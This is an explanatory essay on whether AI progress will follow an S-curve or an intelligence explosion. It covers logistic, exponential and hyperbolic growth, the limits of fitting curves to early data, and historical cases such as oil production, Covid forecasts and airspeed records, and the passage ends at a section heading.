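# S-curves, evolution and intelligence explosions as analogies for AI progress

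## Growth curves and how an argument from analogy works

Forecasters disagree about how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will continue. One camp expects it to accelerate. AI systems already help to build their successors, better systems will help more, and past some point this feedback will make progress extremely fast. The other camp answers that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then slows and levels off. Nobody has seen the later part of the AI curve, so both camps argue by analogy with things that have already grown, such as aircraft speeds, the use of electricity, the human brain and the world economy.

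The argument that AI progress could feed on itself goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Writers now call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, a term that also covers loops in which humans still do most of the work.

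*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent recent statement of the intelligence explosion argument. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. AI systems can run as many copies in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and years of progress might fit into months or less. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) disputes the belief in a fast take-off.

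### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Write A for the quantity that grows, whatever it is, and dA/dt for the speed at which it grows.

Exponential growth follows **dA/dt = kA**, which means that a quantity A grows at a speed proportional to its current level. The percentage growth rate k and the doubling time therefore stay constant. A savings account at fixed interest grows this way.

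Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, follows **dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)**, where L is the ceiling at which the curve flattens. While A is a tiny fraction of L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A rises, that term shrinks towards zero. Growth per year peaks at the inflection point, when A reaches half of L, and each year after that adds less than the year before.

Hyperbolic growth follows **dA/dt = kA^r**, with r above 1. Doubling A more than doubles the speed at which it grows, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Taken literally, the equation has A reaching infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The exponent r is the returns parameter. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

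Every curve in the worked example below starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has r = 1.2. The last column shows the result of multiplying the hyperbolic equation by a bracketed term like the one in the logistic equation, but with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, ceiling 10,000 |
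|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 | 17 | 20 | 98 | 97 |
| 40 | 36 | 55 | 3,125 | 2,260 |
| 50 | 61 | 148 | infinite | 9,900 |
| 60 | 81 | 403 | – | 10,000 |

For the first five years less than 3 per cent separates the highest curve from the lowest. After twenty years the logistic curve still runs only about 4 per cent below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, and its inflection point lies another quarter of a century off. (How much early data can reveal about a ceiling is a hard statistical question in its own right.)

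The hyperbolic column also shows how A can reach infinity in a finite time. With r = 1.2, the growth rate doubles whenever A has risen 32-fold, so each 32-fold rise takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the one after that 6.25, and so on. Although there are infinitely many of these rises, their times add up to only 50 years.

### Where the ceiling lies and when it binds

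The last column is completely flat by year 60, so it is an S-curve. It is also an explosion, because it grows about a hundredfold between years 30 and 50, while the plain exponential grows about sevenfold. Showing that AI progress must eventually level off is therefore not evidence against an explosion before then.

Most people who model intelligence explosions accept that growth has a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He treats the singularity, the date when the modelled quantity becomes infinite, as a sign that the model must break down before then. He notes that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026)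 likewise expect friction to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shape, as it typically does in finite natural systems. They add that nobody knows where friction sets in for automated AI research.

The word "ceiling" can refer to several limits. Ord begins with the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead. A lower ceiling is set by how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall short of what some other method could do with the same computing power. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge. Progress might also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a flaw in the system that began it. Anyone who argues from the existence of a limit needs to specify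 which one, because a ceiling just above present systems would have very different practical consequences from one a million times higher.

The speed of progress can also have a limit, because the generation time (the time one pass around the feedback loop takes) probably cannot shrink to zero. Training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum amount of time. Ord sketches what would happen if each pass still improved AI by a constant percentage. At first, human researchers drive progress at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the passes get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the passes can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, progress nears its ceiling and the curve flattens, so that over a long enough timescale the whole curve looks like a single S.

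The slogan about exponentials and S-curves is thus true but nearly uninformative. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve), agrees that it is true and asks when the bend will come. A good way to predict the bend in an epidemic is to measure how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people can still catch it. That forecast rests on knowledge of the underlying process. AI forecasters understand some parts of the process behind AI progress, such as the construction of data centres, but not others, such as why larger models keep getting better.

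### Inputs, capability, adoption and economic effect

People who plot "AI progress" may be plotting any of four quantities, each of which needs its own axis. *Inputs* are the computing power ("compute"), researchers and money that go into making AI. *Capability* is what a system can do in tests. *Adoption* is how many people and firms use AI, and how heavily. *Economic effect* is how that use changes output, productivity and wages.

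The relationship between inputs and capability is already contentious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make a given amount of compute go about three times as far. Multiplying these and rounding down gives roughly ten times more "effective compute" a year. Capability would then grow linearly if each equal step required ten times more effective compute than the last, but exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute.

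Chess is the standard example of linear growth. A 2018 post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) charts more than thirty years of computer chess, in which hardware and algorithms improved exponentially while playing strength, measured by Elo rating, rose linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, and the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T would grow like T log T. That is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. The post gives this as a reason to doubt Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

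Ord points out that the straight line depends on the scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, about 1.8. The same record is therefore exponential in odds and linear in Elo, and neither scale is obviously the right one. A test score cannot pass 100 per cent, so a curve of test scores must flatten even if the systems' progress does not slow. The average time between a system's failures has no such ceiling, and can rise towards infinity as the score approaches 100 per cent.

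The objection from chess partly holds. Good inferred an explosion from the fact that a machine could design a better machine, and that inference fails if each improvement does too little to speed up the next. But chess records cannot show, on any scale, whether improvements do too little, because chess programs do not write chess programs. Testing this would require measuring how much sooner the next advance arrives when a better machine works on it.

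The later links are just as loose. Princeton CITP cites Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing power, in which a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement changed society gradually. Adoption could also take off while frontier capability stalled, because existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even without growing investment. At fourfold a year, work that takes a billion dollars of compute today would cost a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Adoption has to follow some kind of S-curve because the number of possible users is finite, but that doesn't imply that capability will level off.

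A plateau in investment would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. An S-curve in one of the four quantities does not by itself imply anything about the others, so a forecaster who infers one from another needs a further premise about how they are linked.

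### What an analogy has to carry over

Much the same demand applies when the curve comes from another field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as an inference from a source, the known case, to a target, the unknown case. The two are alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, so the target probably, or at least plausibly, has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way from the Earth to the other planets. They too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they might have inhabitants.

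Grading an argument from analogy by counting resemblances doesn't work, because an extra resemblance can weaken the argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest simple life on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the argument is stronger for the ancient planet, because cold hinders life.

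In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relations in an analogy. If the features of the source are listed in one column and those of the target in another, horizontal relations are the resemblances across the columns, and vertical relations are the connections within a column, especially causal ones. Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, the analogy no longer met Hesse's requirements, however many likenesses remained.

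The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Hesse's rules on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, had no causal theory when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposes two looser requirements. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one. *Potential for generalization* requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

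Infections in an epidemic grow exponentially and then level off because each one leaves fewer people who can still catch the disease. AI has also grown exponentially, but that similarity alone doesn't support the conclusion that AI will level off too. The conclusion depends on whether AI research has a similar kind of depletion. It may well have one because, as Tadepalli observes, researchers can find each idea only once and have already found some of the easy ones. But AI progress can also add to the supply of research labour, whereas infections don't add to the number of people who can catch the disease. The analogy therefore gives a reason to look for a force that slows AI down, but doesn't show when a slowdown would happen.

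The nuclear chain reaction, an analogy often used to argue for an intelligence explosion, needs the same scrutiny. A chain reaction runs away because each fission quickly triggers, on average, more than one further fission. AI research may well differ in that each new idea is harder to find than the last, whereas nuclei don't become harder to split. The analogy therefore holds only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down, and we can't learn whether it does by studying fission.

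Even a good analogy may support less than forecasters want from it. Philosophers separate two senses of "plausible": that a hypothesis has some definite probability, and that it deserves serious investigation. Many analogies in science aimed only at the weaker one, and Franklin closed his list by asking for the experiment. The main analogies in the debate over AI are these:

| Source | What it is said to show about AI | Who uses it |
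|---|---|---|
| Performance of past technologies, such as aircraft speed | Each design nears a limit and levels off, though a successor may carry the trend on | Sceptics stress the limits, their opponents the successors |
| Spread of earlier inventions, such as electricity | Decades can pass between an invention and its effect on the economy | Those who expect slow change |
| The step from apes to humans | Modest changes to a brain can bring very large gains in capability | The explosion side |
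| Evolution as a search for intelligence | A blind process found intelligence, so engineers can; or it took so long that the task must be hard | Both sides |
| Long-run growth of population and output | Growth rates have risen before and could rise again | Mostly the explosion side; sceptics point to slowing population growth |
| Chain reactions and other feedback loops | Growth runs away once each round more than pays for the next | The explosion side; sceptics reply with diminishing returns |

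## What early data can reveal about an S-curve

Early data from an S-curve show how fast a quantity is growing, but they contain very little information about where it will stop. So if AI progress is following an S-curve, forecasters usually can't work out the height or date of its plateau from the data so far.

### Why the growth rate shows before the ceiling

At level A, a quantity on a logistic curve with ceiling L grows at a rate of k(1 − A/L). At level 1, a curve with a ceiling of 10 therefore grows at 0.90k, and a curve with a ceiling of 100 grows at 0.99k. The two growth rates separate clearly only when the lower curve is well on its way to its ceiling:

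| Level reached | Growth rate, ceiling 10 | Growth rate, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99k | 0.999k |
| 1 | 0.90k | 0.99k |
| 2 | 0.80k | 0.98k |
| 5 | 0.50k | 0.95k |
| 9 | 0.10k | 0.91k |

Suppose that k is 40 per cent a year. At level 1, the growth rate is then 36 per cent on the curve with a ceiling of 10 and 39.6 per cent on the other. If an analyst estimates the growth rate from two readings a year apart, each with an error of about 5 per cent, the estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, twice the gap between the curves. The analyst doesn't know k in advance either, so a growth rate of 36 per cent could equally come from a curve with a distant ceiling and a slightly lower k. Only a fall in the growth rate as the level rises is evidence of a ceiling. As the level rises from 0.1 to 1, the growth rate falls by 9 per cent on the first curve and by less than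 1 per cent on the second.

In the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook used simulated data to test how well the early part of a logistic curve reveals its ceiling. He generated sixteen points on a curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no solution when the points came from the far left of the curve, or when they ran up to the inflection point. When they ran up to 88 per cent of the ceiling, the estimates from repeated trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95 per cent, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

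A reader of the post then tried a Bayesian fit, which starts from a rough prior range for each parameter and so always gives some answer. With 10,000 points from the left end of the curve, the fit put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01 with 90 per cent probability (the true value was 1). The ceiling and midpoint were still poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early curve.

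Early data can't rule out a ceiling, for the same reason that they can't locate one, so they don't favour a forecast that exponential growth will continue. Cook calls it naive to extend the left end of a logistic curve as an exponential for ever, even when the data are statistically indistinguishable from exponential growth.

### Ceilings that even perfect data leave open

Statisticians call this problem identifiability, meaning whether data could determine the value of a model's parameter. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if an infinite amount of noise-free data would determine a unique value. It is practically identifiable if the available data determine it precisely enough. More or better data can fix a lack of practical identifiability,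 but a lack of structural identifiability may require a different model.

The ceiling in Cook's simulation is structurally identifiable. A logistic curve has only three parameters, so three perfect readings would pin it down. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this comfort disappears once the forecaster stops assuming that the curve is exactly logistic. They write the equation for an S-curve as

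**dy/dt = k · H(y) · y**

where H is a damping function. H equals 1 when y is near zero, which gives exponential growth, and it falls to 0 at the ceiling, where growth stops. The logistic curve is the special case H(y) = 1 − y/L, in which the braking starts immediately and strengthens in proportion to the level. Real processes need not brake in this way.

Suppose H(y) is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, where L is the ceiling. While y is below L/2, H equals 1 and growth is perfectly exponential. Above L/2, H falls in a straight line to zero. Two such curves, one with a ceiling of 2 and the other with a ceiling of 5, coincide exactly until they reach level 1, so you could not tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect readings below that level. Even data up to the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling, since Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that agree up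 to that point and then settle at different ceilings.

Factors that slow growth only in its later stages are common. Marketers divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come only from the first two groups. If the other groups behave differently, early sales don't show how many of them will eventually buy. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated epidemics in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 per cent. Two versions of the simulation, which differed in immunity levels and incubation periods, produced the same case curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

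A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data still gets a ceiling, because the logistic formula determines the end of the curve from its beginning. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". These fits also tend to err in a consistent direction. In another of their simulated epidemics, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a fit that puts the inflection point at the present puts the ceiling at about twice the current level.

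They therefore suggest treating an estimate of the ceiling made before the inflection point as a lower bound. If there is reason to think that damping is strong from the start, however, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound.

Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether knowing the growth rate helps to estimate the ceiling. They took five readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 per cent of the ceiling, again with errors of 0.05. Their Bayesian analysis started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the mean estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate, k, and 1.04 when they used the true k.

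They conclude that knowing the underlying dynamics improves the estimate, but this simulation is weak evidence for that. The true value, 1, is exactly in the middle of the range from 0 to 2, so estimates unaffected by the data would have averaged 1 anyway. The estimates also had a larger standard deviation when k was known, 0.19 against 0.14. If those figures measure the scatter between runs, the typical error of a single run was about 0.18 when k was unknown and 0.19 when it was known. The average of 0.88 when k was unknown is more informative, because it shows that the fit underestimated the true value even though the curve really was logistic.

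### The case for fitting curves anyway

The forecasting consultant Theodore Modis is more hopeful. In 2007 he estimated that he had fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years. He and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) uses the results to provide look-up tables of the margin of error on each parameter. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true value with 90 per cent confidence.

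That seems to conflict with Cook's simulation, in which data up to the midpoint gave no answer. The different treatment of noise probably explains much of the difference. Cook's errors were fixed at 5 per cent of the ceiling, which is larger than the earliest values on the curve, at only 1 or 2 per cent of the ceiling. Debecker and Modis give the error as a percentage for each point. If that means a percentage of the point's own value, the earliest readings have the smallest absolute errors, and those readings determine the growth rate.

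A more serious limitation of the rule is that forecasters can't know their data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. In practice, they estimate the fraction from the fitted curve. If the fit puts the ceiling too low, it also overstates how much of the curve the data cover, and the tables then give a margin of error that is too small. The tables also describe only data that came from a logistic curve, so they leave out the uncertainty about H.

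In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that whatever program one uses, the fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low as it is allowed", and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. That is usually the fit that gives recent points the most weight, which makes sense because any slowdown appears in them first. This moves the estimate in the right direction, but the procedure doesn't determine how large the correction should be. Even with the correction, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years, though he points out that this was within the expected error.

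The forecaster also has to decide which quantity to fit. Modis used Microsoft's inflation-adjusted revenue as an example. Fitting an S-curve to annual revenue assumes that the company lasts and its revenue levels off, whereas fitting one to cumulative revenue assumes that the company is passing and its annual revenue eventually falls back towards zero. In 2007 Modis preferred the second forecast because he thought Microsoft's niche could well be half full, but he allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different "species". Microsoft's annual revenue has since grown more than fivefold before adjusting for inflation. Its move into cloud computing may count as such a change, but if so, the forecast depended on an event that no fit to past revenue could have revealed.

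Even the choice among S-shaped formulas is hard to settle from data. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, list 29 models that earlier writers had recommended for forecasting technology, and sort them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the best single model, so they combined the forecasts of several. The choice of model can greatly change the predicted ceiling. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has it at about 37 per cent. If yearly growth has just peaked with the level at 1, the logistic implies a ceiling of 2 and the Gompertz a ceiling of 2.7. A combined forecast hedges between them, but it can't remove a bias that all the candidate curves share.

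Modis and his critics both find that early fits put the ceiling too low, and Sandberg and colleagues recommend Modis's weighting method as one way to respond. Both also think a forecaster should have a reason to expect an S-curve before fitting one. For Modis, the reason is that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He considers logistic growth a natural law when those conditions hold, and says the curve will then run to completion unless something happens that has no precedent in the data. Sandberg and colleagues see no reason why the process should be logistic even under those conditions.

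Researchers also agree that fits improve as data accumulate, but they disagree about when the fits become usable. In his contribution to *Forecasting*, a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), Modis reports that some forecasters trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint, and he cites the Debecker tables in reply. Sandberg and colleagues describe a calculation by Daly and colleagues that supports those forecasters. In that calculation, early data are sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling, and the pattern reverses after the inflection point.

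### Oil: a peak called correctly, and what happened next

In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. Production was still rising when he wrote, so the production record alone could not have given him the date. He also used separate estimates of the total amount of oil the country would ever produce, which had to equal the area under the production curve. His estimates were 150 and 200 billion barrels, and the larger one put the peak at about 1970.

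Hubbert's forecast held up for decades. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, fitted a logistic curve to cumulative US oil production, which implies a bell-shaped curve for annual production. Annual production followed this curve closely until about 2008, when the country had extracted about 80 per cent of the total implied by the fit. Companies then began to produce large amounts of oil by fracking, which cracks open rock with high-pressure fluid. By the end of 2015 fracking supplied more oil than the older methods, and in 2018 annual production exceeded the old record. Production by the older methods kept declining much as before. Hubbert's ceiling was about right for the technology of his time, but fracking added production with a separate ceiling.

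Hubbert also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many other forecasters have since announced an imminent world peak, yet production was still increasing when Sandberg and colleagues reviewed the predictions in 2021. The forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, because the Earth contains a finite amount of oil. But the date of the peak depends on how much of that oil people will be able to extract at a price they will pay, and forecasters can't work that out just from knowing that the total is finite.

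Modis then fitted a separate logistic curve to fracked oil, using data up to 2018, which covered 30 per cent of the curve if the fit was right. He put the uncertainty on the ceiling at 30 per cent either way and the midpoint at February 2021, give or take a year and a half. Adding conventional oil, he forecast total US production of about 4.1 billion barrels in 2020, 2.9 billion in 2025 and 1.3 billion in 2030. The 2020 forecast was close, but in 2024 the country produced about 4.8 billion barrels, a record at the time, when his forecast implied that output would already have fallen a long way.

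Logistic curves can also fit a century of data without showing that the underlying process will continue in the same way. In 1977 the physicist Cesare Marchetti used them to describe how coal, oil and gas replaced one another in the world's energy supply. With only a few parameters, his model fitted more than a hundred years of data, but the shares of coal and gas began to stray from the curves in the mid-1960s. Proponents expected the deviations to disappear. Instead they grew, and Modis now calls the original model "unquestionably no longer valid".

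### Epidemics, solar power and birth rates

Covid-19 allowed forecasters to test the method on many outbreaks at once. In March 2020, *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, by Tátrai and Várallyay, fitted curves to Chinese regions where the outbreak had ended and found that the error depended on how much of the curve the data covered. It proposed that predictions become reliable once cases exceed a third of the final total. Like the Debecker tables, this rule is circular, because nobody knows the final total in advance. Sandberg and colleagues note that the paper greatly underestimated several final totals.

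Other forecasts that year went wrong in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues report that a peer-reviewed paper by Peipei Wang and colleagues, published in July 2020, predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. Debecker and Modis's *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (June 2020) analysed 25 badly affected countries in which, by their account, the virus had completed more than 95 per cent of its curve, which could be true only of the first wave.

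Part of the trouble was that the epidemic's limit kept changing, because people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when they fell. In the *Forecasting* review, Modis fits two successive S-curves to daily infections in most of the United States between March and July 2020, each ending in a plateau. He interprets each plateau as the number of infections Americans were willing to tolerate at the time. On that reading, the limit in the summer of 2020 depended more on public attitudes than on how many people could still catch the disease, and past cases are a poor guide to how attitudes will change.

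Official projections of other trends have also levelled off too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition projected that yearly additions would level off or even dip, but they kept growing. United Nations demographers similarly kept expecting the decline to slow in countries with falling birth rates, but it continued at the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, but those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

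These two cases are weaker evidence against curve-fitting than the Covid forecasts are. The energy agency's projections are scenarios that depend on assumptions about government policy, and neither organisation simply fits a logistic curve to past data. The cases still suggest that experts' forecasts, like fitted curves, tend to bend soon after the latest observation. In Alexander's other example, a team fitted a sigmoid to METR's measurements of AI in early 2026, and the next model's result was above the curve.

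### Where a ceiling can come from

In an epidemic, a forecaster can estimate a ceiling from theory before the case curve shows any sign of one. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. In a population of P people who mix at random, the disease can no longer grow once P(1 − 1/R₀) of them have become immune through infection. That is a third of the population if R₀ is 1.5 and two thirds if R₀ is 3. Data on similar diseases or on people's contacts can improve this estimate. R₀ is still highly uncertain early in a new epidemic, and people do not mix at random, but a forecaster can investigate these weaknesses separately, which is impossible with a ceiling from a curve-fitting program.

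Even with a reliable estimate of the ceiling L, a forecaster can't predict the timing without also knowing how growth slows along the way. The H functions above show how much this slowing can vary. If there is good reason to think the curve is symmetric, the forecaster can use the first half to predict the second, but only after the inflection point has passed.

Anyone who forecasts that AI progress will level off therefore has to name a limit, estimate how much of the limiting resource remains, and explain how quickly progress slows as that resource runs out. Where nobody understands the process well enough to do this, Alexander falls back on Lindy's rule, which uses how long a trend has lasted to estimate how much longer it will continue. Either way, the forecaster has to defend the ceiling with evidence or assumptions from outside the curve fit.

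## How the performance of past technologies grew

If the performance of past technologies usually levelled off as engineers approached a limit, forecasters have some reason to expect the same of AI. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), Richard Foster of the consulting firm McKinsey argued that performance follows an S-curve when plotted against research effort rather than time. At first, effort produces little improvement because engineers are still learning how the technology works. Progress then speeds up, and it slows again near a physical limit. Foster warned that established companies tend to keep spending on a technology that is near its limit while a newcomer develops one with a higher limit.

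A technology can stop improving because it has reached its limit or because people have stopped working on it. A chart of performance against time shows a flat line in both cases, while a chart of performance against cumulative effort shows one only in the first. A technology also reaches its limit sooner when effort is growing. If cumulative effort doubles every two years, a technology that has received half the effort it needs to reach its limit will get there in two years.

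Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested Foster's claim on the disk drive industry in two 1992 papers. Drives read and wrote data with heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and engineers expected ferrite heads to reach a limit on how densely they could pack data. IBM began moving to a new design, the thin-film head, in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving ferrite heads for years and reached far higher densities with them than IBM had. Christensen found that components did follow S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. He suggested that progress may stop because engineers have forecast a limit and moved on, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling.

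A limit derived from theory may also apply more narrowly than people think. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a threshold temperature, and physicists took the leading theory of 1957 to rule out thresholds above about 30 kelvin. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that researchers reached that level in 1986 with a surprising ceramic material, and that related ceramics had raised the record to about 125 kelvin by 1988. Experts' belief that a limit is near is therefore only weak evidence that it is, but it is still some evidence, since thin-film heads did eventually replace ferrite.

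### How a chain of S-curves can look like one exponential

Suppose engineers invent a series of technologies, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. The first has a ceiling of 10 and reaches its midpoint in year 10, the second has a ceiling of 100 and reaches its midpoint in year 20, and so on every ten years. Each follows a logistic curve with k at 50 per cent a year. The record at any moment is the performance of the best technology available. In the last column of the table, the fourth technology never arrives.

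| Year | Record, chain continues | Plain exponential | Record, chain stops after the third technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 16 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 92 | 158 | 92 |
| 30 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 924 | 1,581 | 924 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 993 |
| 45 | 9,241 | 15,811 | 999 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Every technology in the chain flattens, yet the record rises tenfold each decade and stays within a factor of two of the exponential. This exponential growth depends on when new technologies are invented and how much each one raises the ceiling, and S-curves don't guarantee either. If each new ceiling were only three times the last, or if the inventions came twenty years apart, long-run growth would be much slower. The model of AI progress by Ge, Bastani and Bastani multiplies sigmoids together instead of taking the best one.

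The two chains have identical records up to year 35. Growth slows after year 30 in both, but it also slowed after years 10 and 20, so a forecaster can't tell from the record alone whether this slowdown is the last. The difference is visible only in technologies that don't yet hold the record. In year 35 of the unbroken chain, the fourth technology performs at 759 and is improving by 46 per cent a year, while the third has slowed to 4 per cent. To find the next S-curve, a forecaster should look for a technology that is worse than the current best but improving much faster.

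The successor's ceiling is harder to predict. Modis calculates that one S-curve follows another most smoothly when the new process is 3 per cent complete and the old one about 90 per cent, but 3 per cent is far too early to estimate the new curve's ceiling.

### Airspeed: a chain that ended

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. By 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt had reached 469, and in 1945 a Gloster Meteor with jet engines reached 606. The Fairey Delta 2 raised the record to 1,132 in 1956, and an American YF-12A reached 2,070 in 1965. In 1976 the SR-71 Blackbird flew at 2,193 miles an hour, only 6 per cent faster than the YF-12A, and its record still stands fifty years later.

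A forecaster in the late 1950s could not have told from the airspeed record that its rapid growth was about to end. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the record's average growth jumped from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year with the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft. Within a decade, growth had almost stopped. But an exponential curve drawn through the 1903 and 1976 speeds would put today's record above 40,000 miles an hour, well beyond the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

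Physics ended the earlier links in this chain. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, and jet engines removed that limit. At three times the speed of sound, friction and compression of the air heat an aircraft so much that the SR-71's builders had to make most of it from titanium. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the end of the chain to the limits of ramjets, engines that compress air using the aircraft's own speed, and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. (Strictly, the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed.)

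The economic half of that explanation is probably more important. The X-15, a rocket plane, had already carried a pilot at 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, although its speed didn't count for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. By then air forces had less use for faster aircraft. The first intercontinental missile had flown in 1957, and Grace estimates that such missiles cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The speed of weapons jumped while the speed of aircraft was nearing its plateau, so whether the trend "ended" depends on which one a forecaster plotted.

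Grace also argues that people could have foreseen this leap. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone who followed both trends could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as rockets had the range. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, followed the same pattern. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships on that route until they could fly the whole distance, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships.

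### Computing hardware: a chain that ran for decades

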